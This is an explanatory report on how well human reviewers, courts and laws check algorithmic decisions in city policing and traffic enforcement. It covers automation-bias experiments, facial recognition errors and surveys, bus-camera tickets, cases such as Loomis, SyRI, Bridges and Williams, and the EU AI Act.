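When a city system singles someone out, an official is usually supposed to check the result. Hong Kong's police say that people review what SmartView flags, and in London an officer decides whether to stop someone after an alert. These checks protect residents only if officials notice when the system is wrong. In experiments, officials often miss its errors, though seldom because they believe everything a computer tells them. Residents have even less chance to check the results. In polls, most say that facial recognition helps the police, and most are also uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives.

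### Following advice for the wrong reasons

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice despite other evidence against it. A police sergeant shows it if she sends a patrol to an address because a program says a burglary suspect is there, even though her file says he is in hospital. If she follows such advice only when the suspect belongs to an ethnic group she associates with burglary, she shows selective adherence, which means accepting advice when it fits a stereotype.

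Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants judged teachers after reading a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In all three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

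Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no evidence of automation bias. But their comparison shows only that people didn't defer to a computer more than to a human expert. People who accept bad advice equally from both would produce the same result.

The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Only the third experiment used civil servants, and they showed no such pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but there are no results from civil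 servants before the scandal for comparison. If the explanation is right, this alertness may fade.

ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a notice from a Dutch research project on police algorithms, describes an experiment by Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen. Dutch police officers received recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted a recommendation only when it agreed with what they already thought, and explaining the recommendation didn't change this.

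That stubbornness protects residents when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but it is no use when a city buys the software to correct the officer's habits. An officer who thinks the trouble is always in district A will accept a forecast of trouble there and ignore one for district B. His patrols would then create the same feedback loop as in the urn model.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

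The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct discriminatory advice when their own money is at stake. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and decide how much of a small loan to repay. They used the results to train programs to predict, from a person's details, who would do well.

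Next, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks chose which person to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of these people. Their pay depended on how one of their choices had actually performed. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a program that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

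Participants followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair program favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory program favoured men. Participants who decided alone also favoured Germans over Italians, and the fair program didn't remove that preference.

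Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The result is evidence against expecting a reviewer to filter out bad advice, because these professionals rejected good and bad advice at much the same rate. They also rejected a great deal of it, probably more than a police force would put up with. Most of them would have earned more by following either program every time.

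Participants in the experiment earned about six euros, and nobody could complain about their decisions or lose a job over them, so it can't show how an officer behaves with a commander watching. But the researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. If a police force rewards arrests, its reviewers may likewise put arrests before their own view of fairness. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research should cover both these biases and the organisational problems that come with them.

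Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment followed biased advice much more closely, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the personnel trade magazine HCAMag. They chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. When the simulated AI favoured one race, so did the participants. Bias dropped by only 13% when they first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

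### Officers with a face match

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition in 2018 and 2019. Of the 42 matches the pair could assess, officers judged 26 credible enough to act on, but only eight proved correct. According to Computer Weekly, Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach whomever the system had matched.

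The officers' review still helped. They rejected 16 of the 42 matches, and if all 16 were wrong, this raised the share of correct matches from 19% to 31%. But at least 14 of the 26 people they decided to stop weren't the person on the watchlist.

London's system now makes far fewer errors, and about 99% of its alerts are correct. An officer who acts on every alert will almost always be right, so she has less reason to look hard at the photograph. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this kind of problem with 181 professional recruiters. Those who had a better AI made less effort and judged applications less accurately than those who had a weaker one. He concludes that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is lower quality, depending on the people involved.

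Dell'Acqua's finding is a reason to doubt that officers add much protection once the software is good, and to put more effort into checking the software itself. Police still shouldn't buy worse software to keep officers attentive. If good software sends ten false alerts a year and officers catch none, ten innocent people get stopped. If worse software sends 500 and attentive officers catch 90% of them, 50 innocent people get stopped.

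There is little newer evidence about police staff. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues write in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) that the use of AI to help people match faces has risen steeply, but its effect on their decisions is still not well understood. In July 2026, Britain's College of Policing was recruiting for an experiment on how analysts assess risk with AI help, described in *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*. It wants at least 120 responses. If it gets 120 and splits them between two groups, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be chance.

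### Seventy-two seconds for each alert

Even a careful reviewer needs time. Suppose a city's systems send 2,000 alerts a day to five reviewers, who each work an eight-hour shift:

5 × 8 × 3,600 = 144,000 seconds

144,000 ÷ 2,000 = 72 seconds for each alert

This is the best case, since it assumes reviewers take no breaks and write no notes. If breaks and notes take two hours of each shift, reviewers have 54 seconds per alert. Alerts also don't arrive evenly. If 300 come in between 11 p.m. and midnight on a Saturday, when two reviewers are on duty, each reviewer has 24 seconds per alert.

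In 72 seconds, a reviewer can probably compare two photographs but can't phone a court to ask whether a warrant is still valid. If a proper check takes three minutes, the five reviewers can do 800 a day and must approve the other 1,200 alerts without one. Checking them all would take 13 reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a machine's advice, so reviewers may most readily approve the alerts that most need attention.

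Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Suppose 1% of the city's 2,000 daily alerts, or 20, are wrong. Reviewers who miss 30% of these would catch 14 and let six through. If they also mistakenly reject 2% of the correct alerts, each day's review would spare 14 innocent people and lose about 40 correct matches. A city should know it is making this trade, but it might reasonably accept it, because a wrongful stop can do serious harm and many of the 40 would be minor cases.

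Reviewing each decision in this way is impractical for traffic lights. A thousand junctions run 960,000 signal cycles a day, which would leave five reviewers 0.15 seconds for each. Such review is also much less necessary for traffic lights, because the conflict monitor works without human attention and an engineer can approve the next day's plan once. The police have no such device, so they depend much more on the reviewer.

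### Reviewers as an excuse

The law professor's usual remedy for a doubtful algorithm is to add a person. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world that do this. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must be able to use their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. (What such rules require in court is a separate question.)

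Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks these rules can make matters worse. When critics call an algorithm biased or inaccurate, the agency that wants to use it can reply that a person will make the final decision, which reassures people enough for the purchase to go ahead. But the person can't reliably spot the errors, so the harm happens anyway. The agency and the supplier can then blame the official who approved the decision, even though she didn't choose the system.

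One of his examples is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the human services department uses a program that scores reports of child neglect. The department claimed the program would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff use their own discretion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that this discretion helped somewhat. When a fault made the program show some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the right ones. They could also rely on the caller's account and the family's records.

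Green acknowledges this study, but most of the evidence he collected is less encouraging. Police in Detroit deferred to a plainly wrong face match and arrested a man, whereas American judges often overrode a program's advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. In these cases, officials seldom depart from the advice at the right moments. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment suggests the same.

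That supports Green's claim that adding a reviewer doesn't make a bad system acceptable. It doesn't show that a city would be safer without the reviewer, since catching a third of the errors is better than catching none, and Green doesn't recommend removing reviewers. He proposes that the agency first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human review works, and then get public approval before starting. For a police force, that would mean testing the reviewers before putting the cameras into use.

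### When review works

The Allegheny staff had information beyond the program's score, which is probably the most important condition. A sergeant who sees only the photograph and the similarity score can do little more than repeat the software's comparison. If she also sees that the wanted man is 20 years older than the person in the picture, or that he went to prison last week, she can catch an error that the software couldn't.

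Reviewers also need to learn whether their decisions were right. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the program's, and asked for guidance on when to override the program. A police reviewer finds out whether some of the alerts she approved were correct, because an officer checks, but hardly ever finds out about the ones she rejected.

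Feedback may not be enough to teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor advice. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people failed to learn this even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Accountability seems more promising, since *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a finding that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

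A short training course could lead reviewers to rely too much on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with the help of an AI or a human adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The experiment compared people who already differed, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make sceptical reviewers over-reliant, but a city should test its reviewers after training rather than assume they have improved.

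Testing the reviewers is fairly easy. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures. A police force could likewise mix 40 false alerts a day into the 2,000, with a safeguard so that no patrol acts on one. After ten days it would have 400 results. If reviewers had caught 280, their catch rate on alerts like these would be about 70%, give or take five points. The planted alerts would also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers more attentive. The force would still have to make the fakes resemble the software's real mistakes, and it can only copy the kinds it already knows about.

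### British opinion on police cameras

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has one of the better samples of residents' opinions. The two research institutes surveyed 3,513 people across the United Kingdom in October and November 2024, using a panel that recruits its members at random. The survey asked how beneficial people thought each of eight uses of AI would be and, separately, how concerned they were about each.

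| | Facial recognition in policing | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| See it as beneficial | 91% | 45% |
| Concerned about it | 39% | 75% |
| Most common worry | Police will rely on it too much (57%) | It will be unreliable (69%) |

The survey's only traffic item was driverless cars, so it doesn't show what people think of adaptive signals. Still, the public is much more worried about driverless cars, whose worst errors everyone can see, than about a technology whose errors often stay hidden. That difference is understandable, because a car can kill somebody in a second, but it means a city can't use public worry to judge where it most needs evidence.

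The 91% is also weaker evidence of support than it seems, because a person can think that facial recognition would help the police and still not want it on her street. Of the same public, 54% worried that mistakes would lead to false accusations. Two thirds thought that the technology would identify people more accurately than police officers do, though few of them can have had any way to check.

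Surveys that asked other questions found lower numbers. The UK government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* cites a 2019 survey in which about 70% supported police use of it in criminal investigations. In CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation* (2025), an online survey of 10,114 people aged 14 and over, 61.3% supported the use of AI by police, and 12.4% thought that it undermines what the police can do. The 91% and 61% figures, a few months apart, differ because the surveys asked about different things, not because support fell. People more readily agree that something is "beneficial" than that they "support" it, so a police force can get a higher number by choosing its question.

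### The people whom police stop most

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were fairly or very concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. The survey reached only 198 Black people, so their figure could be off by seven points or more. The five-point difference between Black and Asian respondents could therefore be chance, but the gap between either group and the public is too large to be chance.

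Black and Asian respondents also had stronger specific worries. More than 60% of each group feared false accusations, though the report gives slightly different figures in two places. The fear has some basis for Black Londoners, since eight of the ten people the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in a year were Black. Black and Asian people were also more likely than average to see driverless cars and chatbots as beneficial, so they weren't hostile to technology in general.

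National averages hide this sort of disagreement. Suppose 5% of residents account for most of the stops that follow an alert. If all of them turned against the cameras, support would fall from 91% to no lower than 86%, and the police could still say that nearly everyone agrees with them. A survey meant to show consent should therefore report the opinions of people who live where the cameras are, and sample enough of them to be precise.

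People on low incomes also saw less net benefit across the eight technologies, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and digital skills.

### Trust without information

Many residents have no opinion of their city's AI because they don't know it exists. Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues summarise a survey in Australia, Spain and the United States in an article from Queensland University of Technology. More than 75% of respondents were aware of AI in general, but on average half didn't know that their local governments use it, and 68% didn't know that local governments have, or could have, AI policies. The article gives no sample size or question wording, so the percentages are rough.

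The same team studied 170 local governments that use AI and found that only 26 had published an AI policy by May 2023, so in most places there was no published policy to know about. Residents can't trust a system they have never heard of, and a council is wrong to treat their silence as approval.

Police facial recognition is much better known, and 90% of the British public had heard of it. But King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults conducted with the campaign group Liberty, found significant gaps in awareness of how little regulation there is. Some people may therefore accept the cameras because they mistakenly assume that strict laws govern them, in which case their trust isn't warranted.

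When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make respondents more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier, although the earlier survey didn't cover Northern Ireland. 65% chose procedures for appealing against decisions, and 61% chose information about how a system had reached a decision about them. TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, reports find* reports a newer poll by the institute in which 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. These are people's forecasts of their own feelings, so to find out what changes trust, researchers have to vary the system and compare the answers.

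### What changes people's minds

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,200 people in the United States, reported in *Institutional Factors Driving Citizen Perceptions of AI in Government* (2023). Respondents read randomly assigned descriptions of police using AI. The agency was either a local sheriff or the FBI, and the AI either forecast crime among the public or looked for misconduct by officers. Some descriptions also said whether the agency had the resources and expertise it needed.

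People clearly preferred local use of the AI to national use. It mattered less whether the AI watched the public or the police, and reactions to that depended on people's politics. The agency's competence to run the system had no detectable effect.

This result is discouraging because competence is the only factor in the experiment that bears directly on whether the system will work. A sheriff's department with no trained staff could get more trust than a capable federal agency. Respondents may have had good reasons to favor a local sheriff, who is easier to vote out. They may also have skimmed the sentence about resources, as people do in online surveys. But a city can't assume that residents will notice when its police force lacks the staff to run a system it has bought.

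Explanations sometimes raise trust. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave people a story about either a refused visa or suspected welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the applicant got an explanation of the decision. Explanations affected trust more than access did, and some of the trust extended to the official involved. The effects weren't consistent across the two stories, so they may not apply to a police stop.

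Explanations have been less effective at helping people catch mistakes. They made no difference to the Dutch police officers. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how much weight the program gave to gender and nationality, but still followed it as readily as the fair one. A city that adds an explanation to every decision might therefore gain trust without making fewer errors.

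The same question applies to each of the other changes:

| Change | Effect on residents' trust | Effect on trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Local police run the system instead of national police | Higher, in Schiff's experiment | None by itself |
| The agency has enough staff and expertise | None detected, in Schiff's experiment | Probably large |
| People get an explanation | Sometimes higher, in Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment | Some, if a person can use it to show that the decision was wrong |
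| Outsiders can inspect the algorithm | Less than from an explanation | Some, if experts actually inspect it |
| Laws regulate the system | 72% expect to be more comfortable | Depends on enforcement |
| People can appeal | 65% expect to be more comfortable | Some, where people know about the decision |

Appeals would work better for traffic fines than for most policing. A driver who gets a fine knows about it and may remember where she was, but someone the police stop after an alert may never learn that software was involved.

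Pollsters could cheaply and directly test whether residents' trust is warranted. They could tell half of a sample that about 1% of a system's alerts are wrong, as in London's recent figures, and the other half that about 80% are, as in the trials that Fussey and Murray watched. If both halves trusted the cameras equally, their support would reflect their attitude to the police rather than the cameras' accuracy.

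## What courts and laws let people challenge

An automated traffic fine lists the offence, place and time, usually with a photograph, and the driver can dispute it at an office. Someone whose street gets extra patrols because of a forecast receives no such notice and has no office to appeal to. The law therefore helps people much more with traffic fines than with policing, even though policing can deprive them of their liberty. Most successful court challenges to police and fraud-detection systems have attacked the rules behind a system rather than a particular mistake.

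### Mistaken tickets from New York's buses

In 2024 George Han, a dermatologist in Manhattan, received about a dozen tickets for blocking a bus lane, although he had parked legally. The tickets came from cameras on city buses, which use software to detect illegally stopped vehicles. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports that cameras on two routes mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles. More than 870 of them had parked legally, because nobody had programmed the system to recognise the parking zones that interrupt one of the lanes. The others were ticketed during a trial period when drivers should have received only warnings.

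A city employee is supposed to review every violation before a ticket goes out. The transport department wouldn't explain how its reviewers missed hundreds of legally parked cars, or say how many people review the more than 40,000 violations its cameras issue each day. One driver's summons included a photograph showing him outside the bus lane.

Han first tried to fight his dozen tickets through the official procedure, but he had little success until a local television station covered his story, according to Rose (2025) in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*. Letters of apology followed, and the transit agency cancelled all the mistaken tickets and promised refunds. The camera company, Hayden AI, said the problem was "a configuration issue" and had nothing to do with the AI.

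ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side helps Army veteran with mistaken vehicle identification* (2026) describes an upstate veteran who appealed a Brooklyn speeding ticket with proof that it wasn't her, and lost. The Post-Journal's *County resident given citations for license plate* (2026) describes a disabled man at the other end of the state who got more than a dozen citations for a number plate that is on a city bus, even though the city admits the mistake. These stories show that good evidence isn't always enough, but they can't show how often appeals fail, because people whose appeals succeed rarely call a reporter.

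The bus cameras now cover 67 routes, where buses run about 5% faster on average. Quigley (2026), in *The MTA bus routes that slowed down after cameras began ticketing*, also found drivers hiding their plates with towels or by leaving their car boots open. Those drivers escape fines, while a legally parked driver can still be fined by mistake.

### What an appeal costs

New York City's *MTA bus camera violations* lists fines rising from $50 for a first offence to $250 for the fifth and each later one within a year. A driver wrongly ticketed ten times in a year would owe $2,000. The city suggests several defences for drivers accused of double-parking or stopping at a bus stop, such as a breakdown, a medical emergency or a police officer's instructions. Nearly all of them are for drivers who did stop there, and the list, which isn't meant to be complete, doesn't include camera error.

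Paying a ticket can also end a driver's right to challenge it. amNewYork's *Manhattan appellate court upholds legality of speed camera tickets after years-long battle* reports on drivers who argued that their tickets lacked a legally required certificate. After eight years of litigation, the court rejected the argument and held that the opportunity for a hearing satisfied constitutional due process. Two of the drivers who sued couldn't dispute their tickets at all because they had pleaded guilty and paid.

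Paying a small fine often makes sense even when the ticket is wrong. In Pittsburgh the fine for driving in a bus lane is $25. If a driver earns $20 an hour and contesting the ticket takes two hours, appealing leaves her $15 worse off than paying, even if she wins. The city's parking authority issued 310,000 tickets in a recent year, 66,000 more than the year before, according to CBS News' *Automated cameras blanket Pittsburgh, generating record number of tickets*. If few people appealed, that would be very weak evidence of how many tickets were right.

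An appeal also depends on the recording. If the operator deletes the video after two weeks and the notice arrives in the third week, the driver has only the still picture that the city chose to print. Business Today found no established rules for retaining footage or arrangements for independent audits of the AI cameras on Indian highways such as the one between Bengaluru and Mysuru.

Handwritten tickets are easier to challenge successfully than camera tickets. Feuerherd (2026), in *As NYPD cracked down on quality-of-life violations*, reports that hearing officers threw out 47% of the 98,000 civil tickets that New York police wrote in a year for offences such as public urination. Most of the dismissed tickets had paperwork defects, which officials blamed on handwriting, typos and wrong legal codes. A different office hears camera cases, so the rates aren't comparable, but a camera ticket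 rarely has an illegible address. Automation removes the mistakes that are easiest to win on, while a mistake of fact, such as a wrong map of the kerb, then appears on hundreds of tickets with no paperwork defects.

Because one fault produces many identical errors, a city can also correct them all at once. A school-zone speed camera in Alexandria, Virginia, issued tickets outside its permitted hours for more than six months. FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria police to refund, dismiss tickets after speed camera error* reports that the police dismissed 115 tickets and automatically refunded the drivers, including those who had never appealed. The police also audited the city's other 11 school-zone cameras. This is a much better remedy than 115 separate hearings, and any city that fines people by software could commit in advance to doing the same.

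### Patrols and red lights

Suppose software sends a police car down a street 20 times a month instead of five. Nobody on the street is notified, and no document identifies which resident the decision concerns. If an officer stops a man there, he can challenge the stop, but the court will ask whether the officer had grounds to stop him and will rarely ask why the car was on that street. The residents may be stopped four times as often as people a mile away, even if every stop is lawful.

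American courts make it especially hard to challenge a pattern of policing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could sue for compensation but couldn't get a court order against the practice, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. A resident who objects to a patrol forecast would have the same difficulty, and probably less evidence.

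A driver who waits three minutes at a red light has no legal claim either, since no law entitles her to a green light at any particular moment. This matters less because her loss is small and she can send her councillor a video of the queue.

### Two secret risk models

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged a secret score that the judge had mentioned when sentencing him. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five more under supervision.

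Loomis could see his scores and the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which included 12 earlier arrests. But the company that made COMPAS, the program that scored him, treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret. Loomis could have corrected the form if it had listed the wrong number of arrests, but he had no way to find out whether the program gave each arrest too much weight.

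The court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Any report with a score must carry warnings, including that the program's weights are secret and that nobody had yet checked its accuracy on people in Wisconsin. These limits didn't help Loomis, because the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score.

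The warnings are accurate, but it is odd to tell judges that nobody has validated a tool locally and then let them use it. The warnings may not help much either, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory program despite a similar warning.

The Hague District Court (2020) reached the opposite result on SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records from up to 17 categories of data to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Each risk indicator earned points, and a total above a set threshold could lead to a risk report, which officials could keep for two years. Police and prosecutors could learn of the report on request, but nobody had to tell the person concerned.

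ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* records that seven parties sued, led by a Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights. The government told them very little about SyRI's model, arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and no deep learning. The judges said they couldn't check how the tree worked because the government had shown them neither the model nor the indicators.

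The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a tool. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI was too opaque for the interference with private life to be justified under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The complainants argued that looking harder in those districts would turn up more irregularities there and seem to confirm their reputation, much as patrols do in the urn model. The court agreed that bias was a risk and said it couldn't tell whether the safeguards were enough. ESCR-Net reports that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, and the government did not appeal.

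The two cases ended differently largely because the burden of proof fell on different sides. Loomis had to show that the court had relied on improper information, which was harder because the model was secret. In The Hague, the state had to justify its interference with private life, and secrecy weakened its case. Putting the burden of proof on the state may help a city resident more than a right to see the code, which few people could read.

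The Dutch ruling struck down only one law, and in 2024 parliament passed a broader one on sharing data between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### A German limit on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 on laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police use software to search for connections across separate police databases. Hesse already used such a system, built on software from the American company Palantir. The complainants, who included journalists, lawyers and activists, challenged the laws themselves, so they didn't need to prove that the police had analysed data about them. They would have had almost no way of finding that out.

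The court held that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide in principle how others use data about them. Police records include many people who have done nothing wrong, such as witnesses, victims and bystanders. The court still allowed automated analysis, under conditions that depend on the kind of data and the method. The more data a program combines, and the more freely it can generate new suspicions, the more serious and specific the danger must be before the police may use it. A program that only looks up a named suspect's old addresses needs much less justification than one that produces a list of new suspects.

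Hamburg's provision was void immediately. Hesse could keep using its system under tighter limits until the end of September 2023, and it amended its law that summer. The system remained in use with narrower permission, which is a fairly typical result of a successful case.

### Who and where: facial recognition in Britain

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near two deployments of live facial recognition by South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018. He wasn't on a watchlist, and if the cameras scanned him, the software deleted his facial data almost at once. The police did not dispute that the system had recorded him. He lost his case in the first court but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal, according to its summary of the judgment, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

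In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police's use of facial recognition cameras was unlawful, mainly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The police had also prepared a deficient data protection assessment and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though there was no clear evidence that it was. The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the use of the cameras was disproportionate, because they considered the effect on him minor and the possible benefits great.

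His lawyer argued that people who never know a camera has scanned them can't complain. The judges replied that the police had done what they reasonably could to announce each deployment. That answer works for a van with signs around it, but it would work less well for thousands of permanent cameras, such as Hong Kong's.

The court granted a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, and the force didn't appeal. Other forces then knew what their policies needed to include. The Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy in September 2024, and in April 2026 two people challenged it and lost.

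One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a community worker. Officers stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to his brother. They asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who said the cameras discouraged people from protesting. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) dealt only with the September policy, so it didn't decide whether the earlier rules used to stop Thompson were lawful.

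The judges found that the policy answers the questions Bridges had raised. It allows cameras at crime hotspots, at protected events and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), the police find hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London, scoring each one on three years of crime data, and picking those in the top 25% within each local command's territory. If that means the top quarter of hexagons, a quarter of every territory will always qualify, however little crime it has. The scores are also based on recorded crime, so they have all the weaknesses of police records.

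The court refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked, because the reports didn't bear on whether the policy was lawful. It said it was not judging the merits of the technology. That is a proper limit on a court's job, but it means the police can't cite the judgment as evidence that the cameras are accurate, effective or worth their cost.

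Page lists other questions the case left open. The claimants did not argue that the cameras were unnecessary, and they barely pressed the discrimination argument. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the matter speculation, although the police had already piloted them in Croydon. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

### An arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A program had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody. He found out about the software by accident during questioning, when he held a picture of the thief next to his own face and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

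Williams sued in 2021 and settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result. They also may not put the person the software suggests straight into a photo line-up and treat a witness's choice as confirmation. The second rule matters because the software picks people who look like the suspect, and a witness can easily make the same mistake. The police also agreed to train officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

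Williams's complaint changed police practice more than any other individual complaint described here. But it began with a detective's careless remark. Without that remark, Williams might have blamed a bad witness, and nobody would have reviewed the earlier warrants. A settlement also binds only the parties, so a police force in the next county can keep its existing practices.

### The EU's AI Act

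The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts systems by use. It bans some and classifies others as "high-risk", which brings duties such as record-keeping, testing and human oversight.

| Use | Treatment | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Banned if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime | 2 February 2025 |
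| Real-time facial recognition by police in public | Banned | Missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, suspects in listed serious crimes | 2 February 2025 |
| Other assessments of a person's risk of offending | High-risk | Narrow supporting tasks that don't profile anyone | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in the management of road traffic | High-risk | No duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and no right to an explanation | 2 December 2027 |

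The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in the table and to August 2028 for others.

The Act's ban on crime prediction covers predictions about people. A list of people like Chicago's would probably break it, unless the police could show that officers had independently assessed each person on facts linked to a crime. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban. Such forecasts don't clearly appear on the Act's high-risk list either, so software like that in the urn model could operate with few restrictions under the Act.

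The rules on live facial recognition are stricter. A country must first pass its own law permitting it. The police then need approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start and apply within 24 hours. They may search only for specific people, and for suspects only where the offence is on a list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. These rules don't apply in London, because Britain has left the EU, but the city's watchlist of about 17,000 people, some of whom were not wanted for arrest, would be hard to fit into them. Searching recorded footage for a face is classed as high-risk rather than banned.

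Under the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they should watch for automation bias. When a system identifies someone by their face, two trained people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt its police by law if it considers this disproportionate. Without the exemption, a city with 2,000 alerts a day would need 4,000 checks a day.

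Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. A person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the part it played. Neither rule covers road-traffic safety components. This exemption is sensible for signal controllers, because there is rarely an individual decision to explain. But it may not cover many controllers anyway. A safety component is one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people, and a city could argue that a timing program backed by a conflict monitor meets neither condition.

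### When a score counts as a decision

Europe's general data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court summarised the rule as a general ban on fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The obvious way around it is to have an employee approve whatever the computer proposes.

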